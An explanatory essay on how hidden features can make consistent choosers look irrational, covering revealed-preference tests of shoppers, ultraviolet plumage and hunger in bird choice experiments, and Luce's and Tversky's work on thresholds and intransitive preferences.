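| Shopper and day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Basket | Cost | Cost that day of her other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 oranges | $5 | $4 |
| Nora, Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 orange | $5 | $4 |
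| Lena, Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 oranges | $4 | $5 |
| Lena, Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 1 orange | $7 | $2 |

Nora's choices violate GARP. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had a dollar left for another apple. If more fruit is always better, Monday's basket must have higher utility than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and an extra orange, so Tuesday's must have higher utility than Monday's. Lena's choices aren't contradictory, because she couldn't have bought Tuesday's basket with the $4 she spent on Monday.

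*Afriat's theorem*, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, guarantees that a utility function fits every record that satisfies GARP. The function can even be continuous and strictly increasing, meaning that more of any good raises utility. For Lena, one such function is the smaller of

a + 2o − 4 and 0.4a + 0.2o − 0.4,

where a is the number of apples and o the number of oranges. Monday's basket has utility 0 and Tuesday's has utility 1. Nothing she could have bought on either day for the amount she spent would have done better.

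The test needs the requirement that more is better. Without it, a constant utility function would fit any purchases, because it makes the buyer indifferent between everything, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. The test can also fail when goods are sold only in whole units. If the cheaper basket left Nora with only 40 cents more and no fruit cost that little, she would gain nothing by choosing it, and a violation might not rule out a coherent utility function. But if she could spend the 40 cents on something sold in any amount, such as petrol, the test works again, even if the analyst has no record of it.

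Whether Lena passes also depends on what she does with money she doesn't spend. Suppose she could have spent any amount on either day and kept the change. On Monday she preferred two oranges for $4 to Tuesday's basket for $5, which must be better than the same basket for $7. On Tuesday she preferred that basket for $7 to two oranges for $2, which must be better than two oranges for $4, so her choices contradict each other. She is consistent if the options are baskets of fruit and her budget was fixed each day, but not if they are combinations of fruit and money. A hidden feature, such as being paid on Tuesday, could explain the inconsistency.

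A hidden feature can explain Nora's purchases only if it changes from day to day. If every orange contains the same amount of something the analyst didn't record, a utility function over apples and oranges already allows for it. But Monday's oranges may have been sweeter than Tuesday's. If the analyst treats "Monday orange" and "Tuesday orange" as different goods, neither basket was available on the other day. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes it impossible to find one, whatever Nora buys.

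### Are consistent people consistent shoppers?

Real shoppers rarely satisfy GARP perfectly, so economists usually measure how far they are from satisfying it. The most common score is the *critical cost efficiency index*. A shopper with a score of 1 satisfies GARP, while a score of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each basket she bought at least as high as any basket more than 5% cheaper. Nora's score is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears once we count only alternatives that cost no more than 80% of what she spent.

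Some researchers have treated such scores as a measure of how well people make decisions in general. Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They had two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases for 1,055 people, and invited the same people to an experiment in nearby shops. In each of 22 rounds, a participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out.

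The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. In the experiment, 28.2% of people had no violations, compared with 15.5% in the supermarket. But individual people's scores were uncorrelated between the two settings, and three other measures of violations gave the same result.

The difference between gambling and buying food may explain some of this, but probably not all. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided tokens between two risky accounts, divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, and spent a budget on ham and tomatoes. Their scores for risk correlated 0.41 with their scores for sharing and 0.31 with their scores for food. Food choices in the experiment were related to choices about risk in a way that food choices in the supermarket weren't. Customers' supermarket scores in one year were only weakly related to their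 scores in another, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.19.

This makes it hard to treat a violation in supermarket data as a sign of irrationality. The analyst's categories are very broad. "Meat" covers everything from mince to steak, and its price is the average price per kilo of whatever the customer bought. If she switches from mince to steak, meat appears to have become more expensive. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with just pork and leafy vegetables, and the correlations hardly changed, so broad categories aren't the whole explanation. The data also come from a single retailer, so they don't show what people bought elsewhere.

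The researchers found some of the missing context. Customers bought relatively more vegetables in spring, perhaps because vegetables are freshest then or because people make resolutions after the Chinese New Year. Their choices also differed between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases. Hidden features like these can make a coherent shopper look inconsistent, but their measured effects are small. Combining spring and autumn purchases lowered the score by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.009 when the researchers divided the same months at random.

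High scores can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues reshuffled each person's spending shares among the rounds or months and checked how often the reshuffled record was more consistent than the real one. This happened less than 5% of the time for 77% of participants in the experiment, but for only 23% of supermarket customers. So although the average supermarket score was 0.946, most customers' actual purchases weren't clearly more consistent than the same spending shares in a random order.

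Violations in the experiment are somewhat stronger evidence of inconsistent preferences, because people chose between amounts of money at known odds and the experimenter could record everything on offer. But participants' scores rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second, so some of their early inconsistency may have come from learning how the task worked or what they wanted from it.

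### Why more products make the test easier to pass

Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that recording every product separately can leave the test with almost nothing to detect. An analyst might record products this way to avoid false violations, so that steak no longer counts as expensive mince and fresh apples have their own entry.

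They consider all the ways a shopper could divide her budget on each occasion and ask what fraction of those possibilities satisfies GARP. In an example with two goods and two budgets, it is 40/49, or about 82%. In a similar example with three goods, it is about 95%. In general, for a fixed number of shopping occasions and K goods, the fraction is at least

1 − C·e^(−cK),

where C depends on the number of occasions and c is a positive constant that depends on the prices. As K grows, this approaches 1 exponentially fast. The result requires that relative prices stay within fixed limits and continue to vary between goods as more are added.

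To see why, recall that Nora contradicted herself because each of her baskets would have been cheaper on the other day. With only two fruits, this can easily happen by accident, since she only has to buy more of whichever fruit is more expensive that day. Now suppose there are 1,000 products and Monday's prices are higher on average than Tuesday's. Tuesday's basket would have been cheaper on Monday only if it contained an unusually large share of the few products that cost less on Monday. Someone who spreads her spending at random is very unlikely to choose such a basket, just as someone who tosses 1,000 coins is very unlikely to get 700 heads. Every cycle of baskets requires at least one such basket.

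The effect is large even with a modest number of goods. Crawford and Tian ran simulations in which prices varied about as much as they do in grocery data from Denver. With ten shopping occasions and 11 goods, more than 95% of possible spending patterns passed. With 50 occasions, the share didn't reach 95% until there were 20 goods.

With 24 goods and ten occasions, 99.96% passed. Passing such a test is almost no evidence that a shopper is rational, because someone dividing her money at random would almost certainly pass too. A failure still shows that no stable, increasing utility function over the recorded goods fits her purchases, if the prices and quantities are right. She may have responded to something else.

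An analyst can make the test harder to pass by assuming that preferences are *separable*, for example that a shopper's ranking of different fruits doesn't depend on which cleaning products she has bought. The analyst can then test each group of goods as well as the whole basket. In the simulations with 24 goods, dividing the goods into three groups of eight reduced the fraction that passed to at most 73%, and dividing them into six groups of four reduced it to at most 7%. But a shopper who fails might have coherent preferences that don't divide up this way, for example if she buys lemons to clean her kettle.

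Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption when they test meat and vegetables apart from everything else. With just two categories and 24 months of purchases, their test is strict, and only 6.2% of simulated random shoppers scored above 0.9. But each category contains many different products, so a violation could easily come from a difference between them that the data don't show.

### Products as bundles of characteristics

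Another approach is a *characteristics model*, in which a buyer values a carton of milk only for characteristics such as its fat content, its freshness and whether it is organic. A few characteristics can describe many products, so the analyst can use detailed data without giving each product its own utility.

In *Revealed Preference Analysis of Characteristics Models*, Blow, Browning and Crawford (2008) worked out when a consumer's purchases fit a model of this kind, and applied those conditions to Danish milk purchase records. They also showed how an unrecorded characteristic could account for purchases that don't fit.

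Suppose a shop sells apple juice at $2 a litre, orange juice at $4, and a ready-made mixture of equal parts at $3.50. A customer could make a litre of the mixture herself for $3. If she buys it ready-made, no utility function over the amounts of apple and orange juice can explain why, as long as she prefers more juice to less. Something else about the ready-made juice must be worth at least 50 cents to her, perhaps not having to mix it.

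Because the explanation now puts a dollar value on convenience, later purchases can contradict it. If she refuses the mixture at $3.80, the convenience is worth no more than 80 cents to her. If she then buys it at $5 while the other prices stay the same, a fixed value for convenience can't explain both choices. But the analyst can't add characteristics freely. If every product has its own characteristic, the model allows any utility function over the products, and he is again testing GARP with a long list of goods.

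Economists who study whole markets add unrecorded characteristics for a similar reason. *Discrete choice models with multiple unobserved choice characteristics* describes Steven Berry's 1994 method for relating each product's market share to a single unrecorded characteristic. Suppose two brands of apple have the same price and the same recorded features, but one has 60% of the market and the other 40%. Under a simple logit model, the first brand has an advantage of 0.41 in unrecorded quality, by the same calculation as before. One free number for each brand can match any market shares, so the match is not evidence that the more popular brand is better. The estimate is useful only if it also helps to predict sales elsewhere or at different prices.

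Hidden quality can also mislead the analyst about how much shoppers care about price. If crisp apples cost more and he has no record of crispness, he'll see people buying expensive apples and may conclude that they hardly mind paying more. *Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice* shows that an analyst can still recover both the unrecorded characteristics and the distribution of preferences under certain conditions. One standard requirement is an *instrument*, something that changes the price without changing how much people want the product. A rise in one orchard's delivery costs might work, because it could raise the price of the apples without changing how crisp they are. If sales then fell, the analyst could attribute the fall to the price.

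## Birds: colours and bodily states the experimenter misses

Biologists can test for hidden details more freely than economists, who can't rerun a week of shopping with every apple equally crisp. A biologist can block part of the light that reaches a bird's eyes, or feed the bird before it chooses, and see whether its choices change. Because biologists can't ask the bird what it noticed, they rely heavily on such experiments. They have found hidden features both in the options, such as colours that people can't see, and in the bird, such as how much energy it has in reserve.

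### Ultraviolet plumage

Most birds can see ultraviolet light, which has wavelengths below about 400 nanometres. People normally can't, because the lens and other parts of the eye absorb it before it reaches the retina. Cuthill, Partridge and Bennett (1999), in *UV vision and its functions in birds*, give the peak sensitivities of a starling's four kinds of single cone cell as 563, 504, 449 and 362 nanometres. The last is in the ultraviolet, so two feathers that look the same colour to a person can look different to a starling.

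Male and female blue tits look much the same to people. In 1998, Hunt and others in Britain and Andersson and others in Sweden measured the light that the birds' blue crowns reflect. According to Cuthill and colleagues, both groups found that males had brighter crowns and that the wavelength the crowns reflected most strongly differed between the sexes. The British crowns peaked in the ultraviolet and the Swedish ones at 430 nanometres, which people see as blue. In mate-choice trials, every female chose the male with the brightest crown. Wild birds also tend to pair with partners whose crowns resemble their own. *Female attractiveness affects paternal investment* reports a correlation of 0.73 between partners' ultraviolet colouring in 19 pairs.

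These findings don't prove that females respond to the ultraviolet, because a male with a bright crown might also be healthier or hold a better territory. Cuthill and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial because nobody had tested the effect of altering the ultraviolet. *Offspring plumage coloration as a condition‐dependent signal in the blue tit* (2023) still says only that the crown colour "might function as a sexual signal".

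### Masking the colour

The evidence from zebra finches is stronger. Bennett, Cuthill and colleagues (1996), in *Ultraviolet vision and mate choice in zebra finches*, let females see some males through filters that blocked ultraviolet and others through filters that let it pass. The females strongly preferred the males whose ultraviolet they could see. Blocking ultraviolet also makes a male dimmer, so the researchers tried grey filters that dimmed all wavelengths. These had no detectable effect, which suggests the females were responding to colour.

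A male without ultraviolet might also just look odd, perhaps too odd for a female to recognise as a zebra finch. Hunt, Cuthill and colleagues (2001), in *Is the ultraviolet waveband a special communication channel in avian mate choice?*, point out that the filter had a very strong effect even though several areas of plumage reflect little or no ultraviolet.

Bennett and colleagues got around this problem with leg bands. Every male kept his normal plumage and wore the same number of ultraviolet-reflecting and ultraviolet-blocking bands, which looked identical to people. Females preferred males with a symmetrical arrangement of the two kinds. A person keeping records by eye would not have known why some males did better.

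Andersson and Amundsen masked the colour directly on male bluethroats, whose throat patches reflect both blue and ultraviolet. They treated some patches with sunblock, which removed the ultraviolet, and others with graphite, which darkened the whole patch. Females preferred the males with graphite.

Masking can even reverse an animal's apparent preferences. Female starlings ranked the same males through both kinds of filter. Their choices were consistent under each, but the two rankings differed significantly. A female tested under laboratory lamps that give off no ultraviolet might prefer male P, then prefer male Q in daylight the next day. Repeating the test under the same lamps wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would probably choose P again.

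Biologists don't seem to have called the earlier plumage data incoherent. Bennett and colleagues instead warned that using people to assess birds' colours "may be flawed". Cuthill and colleagues do mention "inconsistent results", but they mean disagreements between experiments, which they think differences in artificial light or one-way glass could explain. The ultraviolet work shows that animals act on differences people miss, but not that their preferences are coherent, since a bird could respond to ultraviolet and still rank males in a cycle.

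### Bees and jays

Biologists have been much more willing to call animals irrational in studies of food choice. Bateson (2002) wrote that the few tests of animal rationality had "all shown evidence of irrational behaviour".

In Sharoni Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), 15 bees chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they gave. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Fixed values for the flowers could explain the other 12 bees' choices.

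Gray jays, which store food in trees for the winter, also made choices that didn't fit a single ranking. In 1997, twelve wild jays in Ontario's Algonquin Park chose between raisins in two wire-mesh tunnels. The larger rewards were further in, where a jay presumably felt in more danger from predators. Each bird chose 50 times from each pair of options.

| Options | Average share choosing the smaller, safer reward | Range across the 12 jays |
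|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm or 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% | 56–86% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm or 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% | 72–100% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm or 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% | 32–60% |

Every jay chose one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. By transitivity they should also have preferred one raisin to three, but as a group they had no clear preference. Five jays took the three raisins more often than the one, but none of these five preferences was statistically significant after correcting for testing 12 birds, so the data don't establish a full cycle.

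An animal could choose this way by comparing the rewards and the dangers separately. For example, a jay might go further from the entrance for two or more extra raisins, but not for one. No set of fixed values for the three options could represent that rule.

Shafir, Waite and Smith found in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* that adding a third option changed both species' relative preference between the original two, much as decoys do in people.

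### What the starlings had eaten

Experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn about them by trial. If the options are food, the animals may be less hungry by the time the test begins. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that this can make a rational animal look irrational. They point out that nobody would call a diner inconsistent for preferring lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later.

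A test of the idea used starlings that pecked coloured keys to get food. The two options of interest were "large" and "quick". The other two were decoys, which gave less food per second of delay.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, including the 60-second break after each trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 seconds | 0.5 | 1.9 |
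| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.25 | 0.9 |

A bird gets five times as much food from each trial with the slow decoy as from one with the small decoy, although the two look equally poor if we count only the delay before the food arrives. If a bird's preference between the large and quick options depends on which decoy it trained with, the decoy may have changed how the bird compares them, or birds trained with the slow decoy may just be less hungry.

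In the first experiment, ten starlings chose between the large option and the quick one with no decoys. The researchers gave them free food to match what they would have eaten from one decoy or the other. The birds preferred the large option overall, and the preference was stronger when they had received less free food (p = 0.008), so hunger alone could change their choices.

The second experiment had two groups of six birds, and every bird trained with both decoys at different times. In one group, the researchers let the decoys affect how much the birds ate. These birds tended to prefer the large option more strongly when they had trained with the small decoy, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The other group received extra food so that each bird ate the same amount with either decoy, and the researchers found no difference (p = 0.68).

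Schuck-Paim and colleagues then checked for violations of regularity, first by comparing two-option trials from training with one decoy to three-option trials from training with the other. Among the birds without extra food, the quick option's share was higher with three options (p = 0.049), which violates regularity. But the birds had also eaten different amounts in the two periods of training. When the researchers compared two-option and three-option trials from the same period, they found no violations in either group.

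They suggest that extra food is worth more to a hungrier bird. The large option always provides three more units than the quick one, but those units matter less to a bird that has already eaten well, so it loses less by choosing the quick one. In a random utility model, eating narrows the utility gap between the options, which makes the bird's choices less predictable.

Monkeys may follow a similar pattern. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a monkey named Ada made several cyclic sets of choices when she was full. But she saw each pair of foods only twice in each condition, so some cycles could be accidental.

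The starling experiment had only six birds in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the decoys themselves. The extra food left the second group better fed overall, which might have weakened its preferences under both decoys. The comparisons within a single period of training avoid that problem, but they involve few birds. Hunger also changed how strongly the starlings preferred the large option, but not which option they generally preferred. Hunger could therefore explain shifts in choice frequencies, but the experiment didn't produce a cycle like the honeybees'.

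### Could hunger explain earlier results?

Schuck-Paim and colleagues found the same possible flaw in a study of hummingbirds. The birds chose between two artificial flowers that yielded 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second, and they preferred the richer one more strongly when the experimenters added a third flower that yielded 59.5. The birds chose this poor flower about 20% of the time. If they divided their remaining visits equally between the other two, their average intake would fall from about 87 to 81 joules per second, a drop of 6%. They may have preferred the richer flower more strongly because they were hungrier, though nobody measured their hunger.

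Schuck-Paim and colleagues re-examined another jay experiment, in which some birds first collected about 62 raisins and others 25. The birds with fewer raisins were later more willing to go deep into a tunnel for a larger reward. Schuck-Paim's team suggests that these birds had more to gain from the extra food.

*State-dependent choice and ecological rationality* (Nevai, Waite and Passino, 2007) describes a later experiment that tested this directly, with the opposite result. Jays received 250 extra raisins before choosing between one raisin 5 cm inside a tunnel and three raisins 45 cm inside. On average, the extra food made them more willing to take the dangerous option, although the change wasn't significant for any individual bird.

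To explain this, Nevai and colleagues propose that a jay's prospects rise slowly at first as its hoard grows, then quickly, then slowly again. A few more raisins won't save a jay whose hoard is much too small for the winter, and a jay with plenty doesn't need them. If *x* is the number of stored items the jay takes into account and V(x) is its resulting fitness, the advantage of the dangerous option is approximately

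g·V′(x) − d·V(x).

Here g is the number of extra raisins, d is the added risk of death, and V′(x) is how much one more raisin improves the jay's fitness. The first term is what the jay gains by taking the risk, and the second is what it stands to lose.

With one set of Nevai and colleagues' parameters, 250 extra raisins raise the probability of choosing the dangerous option from 23% to 39% if the jay starts with 500 stored items, but lower it from 35% to 18% if the jay starts with 1,000. Nevai and colleagues suggest that the jays took account of something like 1,000 items, even though each bird stores tens of thousands a year. They argue that discounting the rest makes sense because other animals steal some of the food and some of it rots.

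That may be true, but an observer who assumes a hoard size only after seeing the results can explain a change in either direction. To test the explanation, he must estimate the hoard beforehand or change it enough to push a bird past the predicted turning point. Nevai and colleagues propose changing the hoard, for example by keeping some jays in captivity for a while or giving them constant access to large amounts of food.

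### An option as insurance

Even an animal that always starts out equally hungry can have a good reason to choose in a cycle. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007), the reason is that the options available now affect what the animal expects later, since an option it doesn't take today can insure it against bad luck tomorrow.

Suppose a bird can visit one of two feeding patches today. If it finds food, it can stop searching and breed. If not, it can visit either patch tomorrow. If it finds food then, it can raise two chicks on average, but if it fails again, it starves and raises none.

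| Patch | Chance of finding food on a visit | Average number of chicks if it feeds today |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 100% | 2.3 |
| Patchy | 50% | 2.4 |
| Jackpot | 10% | 6 |

The bird chooses the patch that gives it the highest expected number of chicks:

- **Jackpot over reliable.** The reliable patch gives 2.3 chicks. The jackpot gives 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, because the bird can always go to the reliable patch tomorrow.
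- **Reliable over patchy.** The reliable patch gives 2.3 chicks, while the patchy one gives 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2.
- **Patchy over jackpot.** Tomorrow's best option is now the patchy patch, where a hungry bird can expect only 0.5 × 2 = 1 chick. Going there today gives 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7 chicks, and the jackpot gives 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

An observer who labels the options by patch sees a cycle, but the bird is choosing between plans that cover both days, and each plan has a fixed value. "Jackpot today, reliable patch available tomorrow" is worth 2.4 chicks, and "jackpot today, patchy patch available tomorrow" is worth 1.5.

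The experimenter could test this explanation by training the bird to expect the same patch tomorrow whatever it sees today. The cycle should then disappear. If the reliable patch is always available tomorrow, the bird should rank jackpot first, reliable second and patchy last. If only the patchy patch is available tomorrow, it should rank reliable first, patchy second and jackpot last.

The time an option takes can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be better than house A if those are the only two for sale. But renovations take different amounts of time, so the possibility of buying house C might make A the best choice.

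### Which violations remain?

Differences in how many raisins the jays had already collected probably don't explain their preferences among one, two and three raisins. The experimenter used each of the six possible orders of the three tests for two birds. We can estimate from the average choices that a jay had collected about 87 raisins in earlier tests before choosing between one and three, and about 83 before choosing between two and three. Those amounts are too similar to easily explain why the jays chose the safer reward so much more often in one test than in the other.

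The insurance explanation is harder to rule out. Each jay saw the same two options on 50 visits in a row, so it could have learned what to expect on the next one. An experimenter could test this by changing the pair at random between visits. If the jays then preferred one raisin to three, their expectations probably caused the original result. If they still had no preference, a rule that compares rewards and dangers separately would be more likely.

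*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain doses, worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Neither hunger nor insurance seems likely to explain this cycle.

A group can produce such a cycle even if each member ranks the options consistently. If a third of the worms ranked three smells A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B, then two-thirds would prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The researchers ruled this out and traced the cycle to individual sensory neurons, in which one smell can alter the response to another. This gives an observer some reason to treat a smell as a different option depending on what accompanies it. But the observer would then need six values to describe three smells, one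 for each smell in each pairing, and still couldn't say which smell the worms liked best.

Such cycles don't seem typical. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists studies that found transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies and even slime moulds.

Transitivity among three options is an easy test to pass. An animal that chose at random from each pair would be transitive 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of choices form a cycle. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish made transitive choices among three males. Random choice would produce about 30, so the females as a group did better than chance, but a transitive result from any one fish is weak evidence that she has consistent preferences.

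An animal can also have coherent preferences that leave it with less food. *Irrational choice and the value of information* describes starlings that preferred an option that signalled in advance whether food was coming. The birds understood the odds. When they could choose between the signals themselves, 83% to 89% of the time they took the one that guaranteed food over signals that meant a 50% chance. They chose the signal that meant no food only about 5% of the time. The researchers suggest that starlings value such information because it would usually help them in the wild. A utility function can include a preference for early information, even when the bird can't use it.

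## Gambles and coffee: differences the chooser cannot see

In the cases so far, the chooser has responded to something that the observer missed. The observer can also know about differences that the chooser can't detect. For example, someone who weighs out the sugar for a cup of coffee knows about differences that the drinker can't taste. Luce (1956) pointed out in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that standard utility theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that people can discriminate perfectly between utilities.

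### 401 cups of coffee

Luce asks us to find someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups. Cup 1 contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 401 has five. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between cup 1 and cup 401, but she prefers cup 1.

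No ordinary utility function can represent her preferences. It would have to assign neighbouring cups the same number, so all 401 cups would get the same number. Regrouping the cups doesn't help either, because if we treat any two cups she can't tell apart as the same option, the whole row becomes a single option.

Luce's solution is to add a threshold. She prefers A to B exactly when

u(A) > u(B) + t,

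where t is a positive number, the smallest difference in utility that she can detect. Psychologists call the smallest detectable change in a stimulus a *just-noticeable difference*. Preferences that fit this formula form a *semiorder*.

Suppose cup 1 has utility −1, cup 2 has −2, and so on, and t is 20. She is indifferent between cups 1 and 15, and between cups 15 and 30, because neither gap is more than 20. But the gap between cups 1 and 30 is 29, so she prefers cup 1, and her indifference is therefore not transitive.

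Her strict preferences are still transitive. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then u(A) is more than t above u(B), which is more than t above u(C). So u(A) is more than 2t above u(C), and she must prefer A to C. We can also test the model this way, because no fourth cup can be within t of both A and C. If she can't tell some cup D from A and can't tell it from C, a fixed threshold doesn't describe her.

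A threshold fixed in grams would be unrealistic, because under Weber's law (1834) the just-noticeable difference is proportional to the amount already there. If our drinker can just detect 5% more sugar, it takes about 33 such steps to get from one cube to five. The formula still works if utility falls with the logarithm of the amount of sugar. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* notes that positive thresholds make the utility function almost unique. In the standard theory only the order of the utilities matters, but here we can also count the noticeable steps between two cups.

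An observer can learn more about her ranking than she could by tasting neighbouring cups. Cups 21 and 22 taste the same to her, yet she prefers cup 1 to cup 22 but not to cup 21, so cup 22 must have lower utility than cup 21. A real drinker wouldn't have such a sharp threshold, so an observer would have to look for a small change in how often she chose cup 1.

Intransitive indifference can cost her money. A dealer could give her cup 1 and offer free swaps for cup 2, then cup 3, and so on. She has no reason to refuse any swap. When she reaches cup 401, he can charge her to get cup 1 back. She can avoid this by comparing each new cup with cup 1 instead of the cup in her hand, which will make her stop before cup 22.

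### Tversky's five gambles

A threshold can produce a cycle of strict preferences if the chooser uses a second feature to break ties. The psychologist Amos Tversky gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores are within three points of each other, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the one with more experience.

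Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Ben has 123 and four years, and Carl has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Carl because of their experience, but prefers Carl to Ann because his IQ is six points higher. This rule, which goes by experience when IQs are close and by IQ otherwise, is called a *lexicographic semiorder*.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to find out whether people really choose this way.

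| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble was on a card that showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a wheel. When two gambles were next to each other in the list, Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in black area and choose the bigger prize. When the choice was between a and e, he expected the same people to choose the better odds.

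The differences between the gambles, unlike those in the coffee example, were large enough for most people to see, since one twenty-fourth of a wheel is 15 degrees. Tversky's explanation is that people treated the difference as too small to matter.

Tversky started with 18 Harvard undergraduates and selected eight for the main experiment. In a preliminary session, these eight had preferred the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, but preferred e to a. They then came back once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make their earlier answers harder to remember, and let them play one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end of each session.

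The first participant's choices show the pattern clearly. Each figure is how often he chose the gamble on the left over the one at the top.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| **b** | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| **c** | | | 80% | 60% |
| **d** | | | | 85% |

He usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e, but he chose a over e only 15% of the time.

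Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if the participant chose it more than half the time. He then tested whether these majority preferences were transitive, a condition known as *weak stochastic transitivity*. Six of the eight participants violated it, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

One participant said he chose the higher payoff when the difference between gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

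The size of the differences between the gambles also mattered. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion with the original gambles. Only six did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability, and eight when he made the differences between prizes smaller. This fits his explanation, since people should be less willing to ignore a larger difference in probability or to choose based on a smaller difference in prizes.

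Tversky found similar cycles when students chose between college applicants. He had again selected the students most likely to produce them. About 31% of the sets of three applicants gave a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected from random variation around transitive preferences. One student who saw his own cycles said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the rule, the student thought it was a reasonable way to choose.

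People can end up in a cycle even when they consider every difference between their options. Suppose someone compares two options one feature at a time, decides how much each difference counts, and adds up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this method is sure to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. If a difference twice as large counts for more than twice as much, some set of options will produce a cycle. Baumann (2022) uses this kind of disproportionate weighting in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* to argue that some intransitive preferences are rational.

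### One ranking or several?

Tversky's use of majorities has a weakness, because a person whose ranking changes can look intransitive without ever having an intransitive preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate this with a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. Over many meetings, he finds that she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

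She explains that she always chooses whichever place is closer to where she has just been teaching.

| Day | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre (A) | Library (B) | Coffee shop (C) |
| Wednesday | Library (B) | Coffee shop (C) | Alumni centre (A) |
| Friday | Coffee shop (C) | Alumni centre (A) | Library (B) |

She prefers A to B on Monday and Friday, B to C on Monday and Wednesday, and C to A on Wednesday and Friday. Each day's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences across the three days form a cycle. Researchers studying worms had to rule out the same effect in a group. Here the hidden feature is the adviser's location, and Jim could have discovered it by writing down the day of each meeting.

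An explanation like this can't account for every set of percentages. Take any strict ranking of A, B and C, and count how many of these three statements are true: A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A. They can't all be true, because that would be a cycle. They can't all be false either, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. So every ranking makes either one or two of them true. If a person's choices come from a *mixture* of rankings, the average number must also be between one and two:

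1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Since P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), we can rewrite the upper limit as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the *triangle inequality*. Jim's adviser is exactly at the upper limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2. His friend Bob's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce these choices, even though the majorities look transitive. If distance explained them, the adviser would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

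Tversky's first participant also exceeds the limit. He chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%, which adds up to 2.15. But each percentage comes from only 20 choices, so the excess could be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together and found that a mixture of rankings would produce a deviation at least this large about a third of the time (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants broke the triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected a statistical error in Tversky's original test and found that only one participant significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

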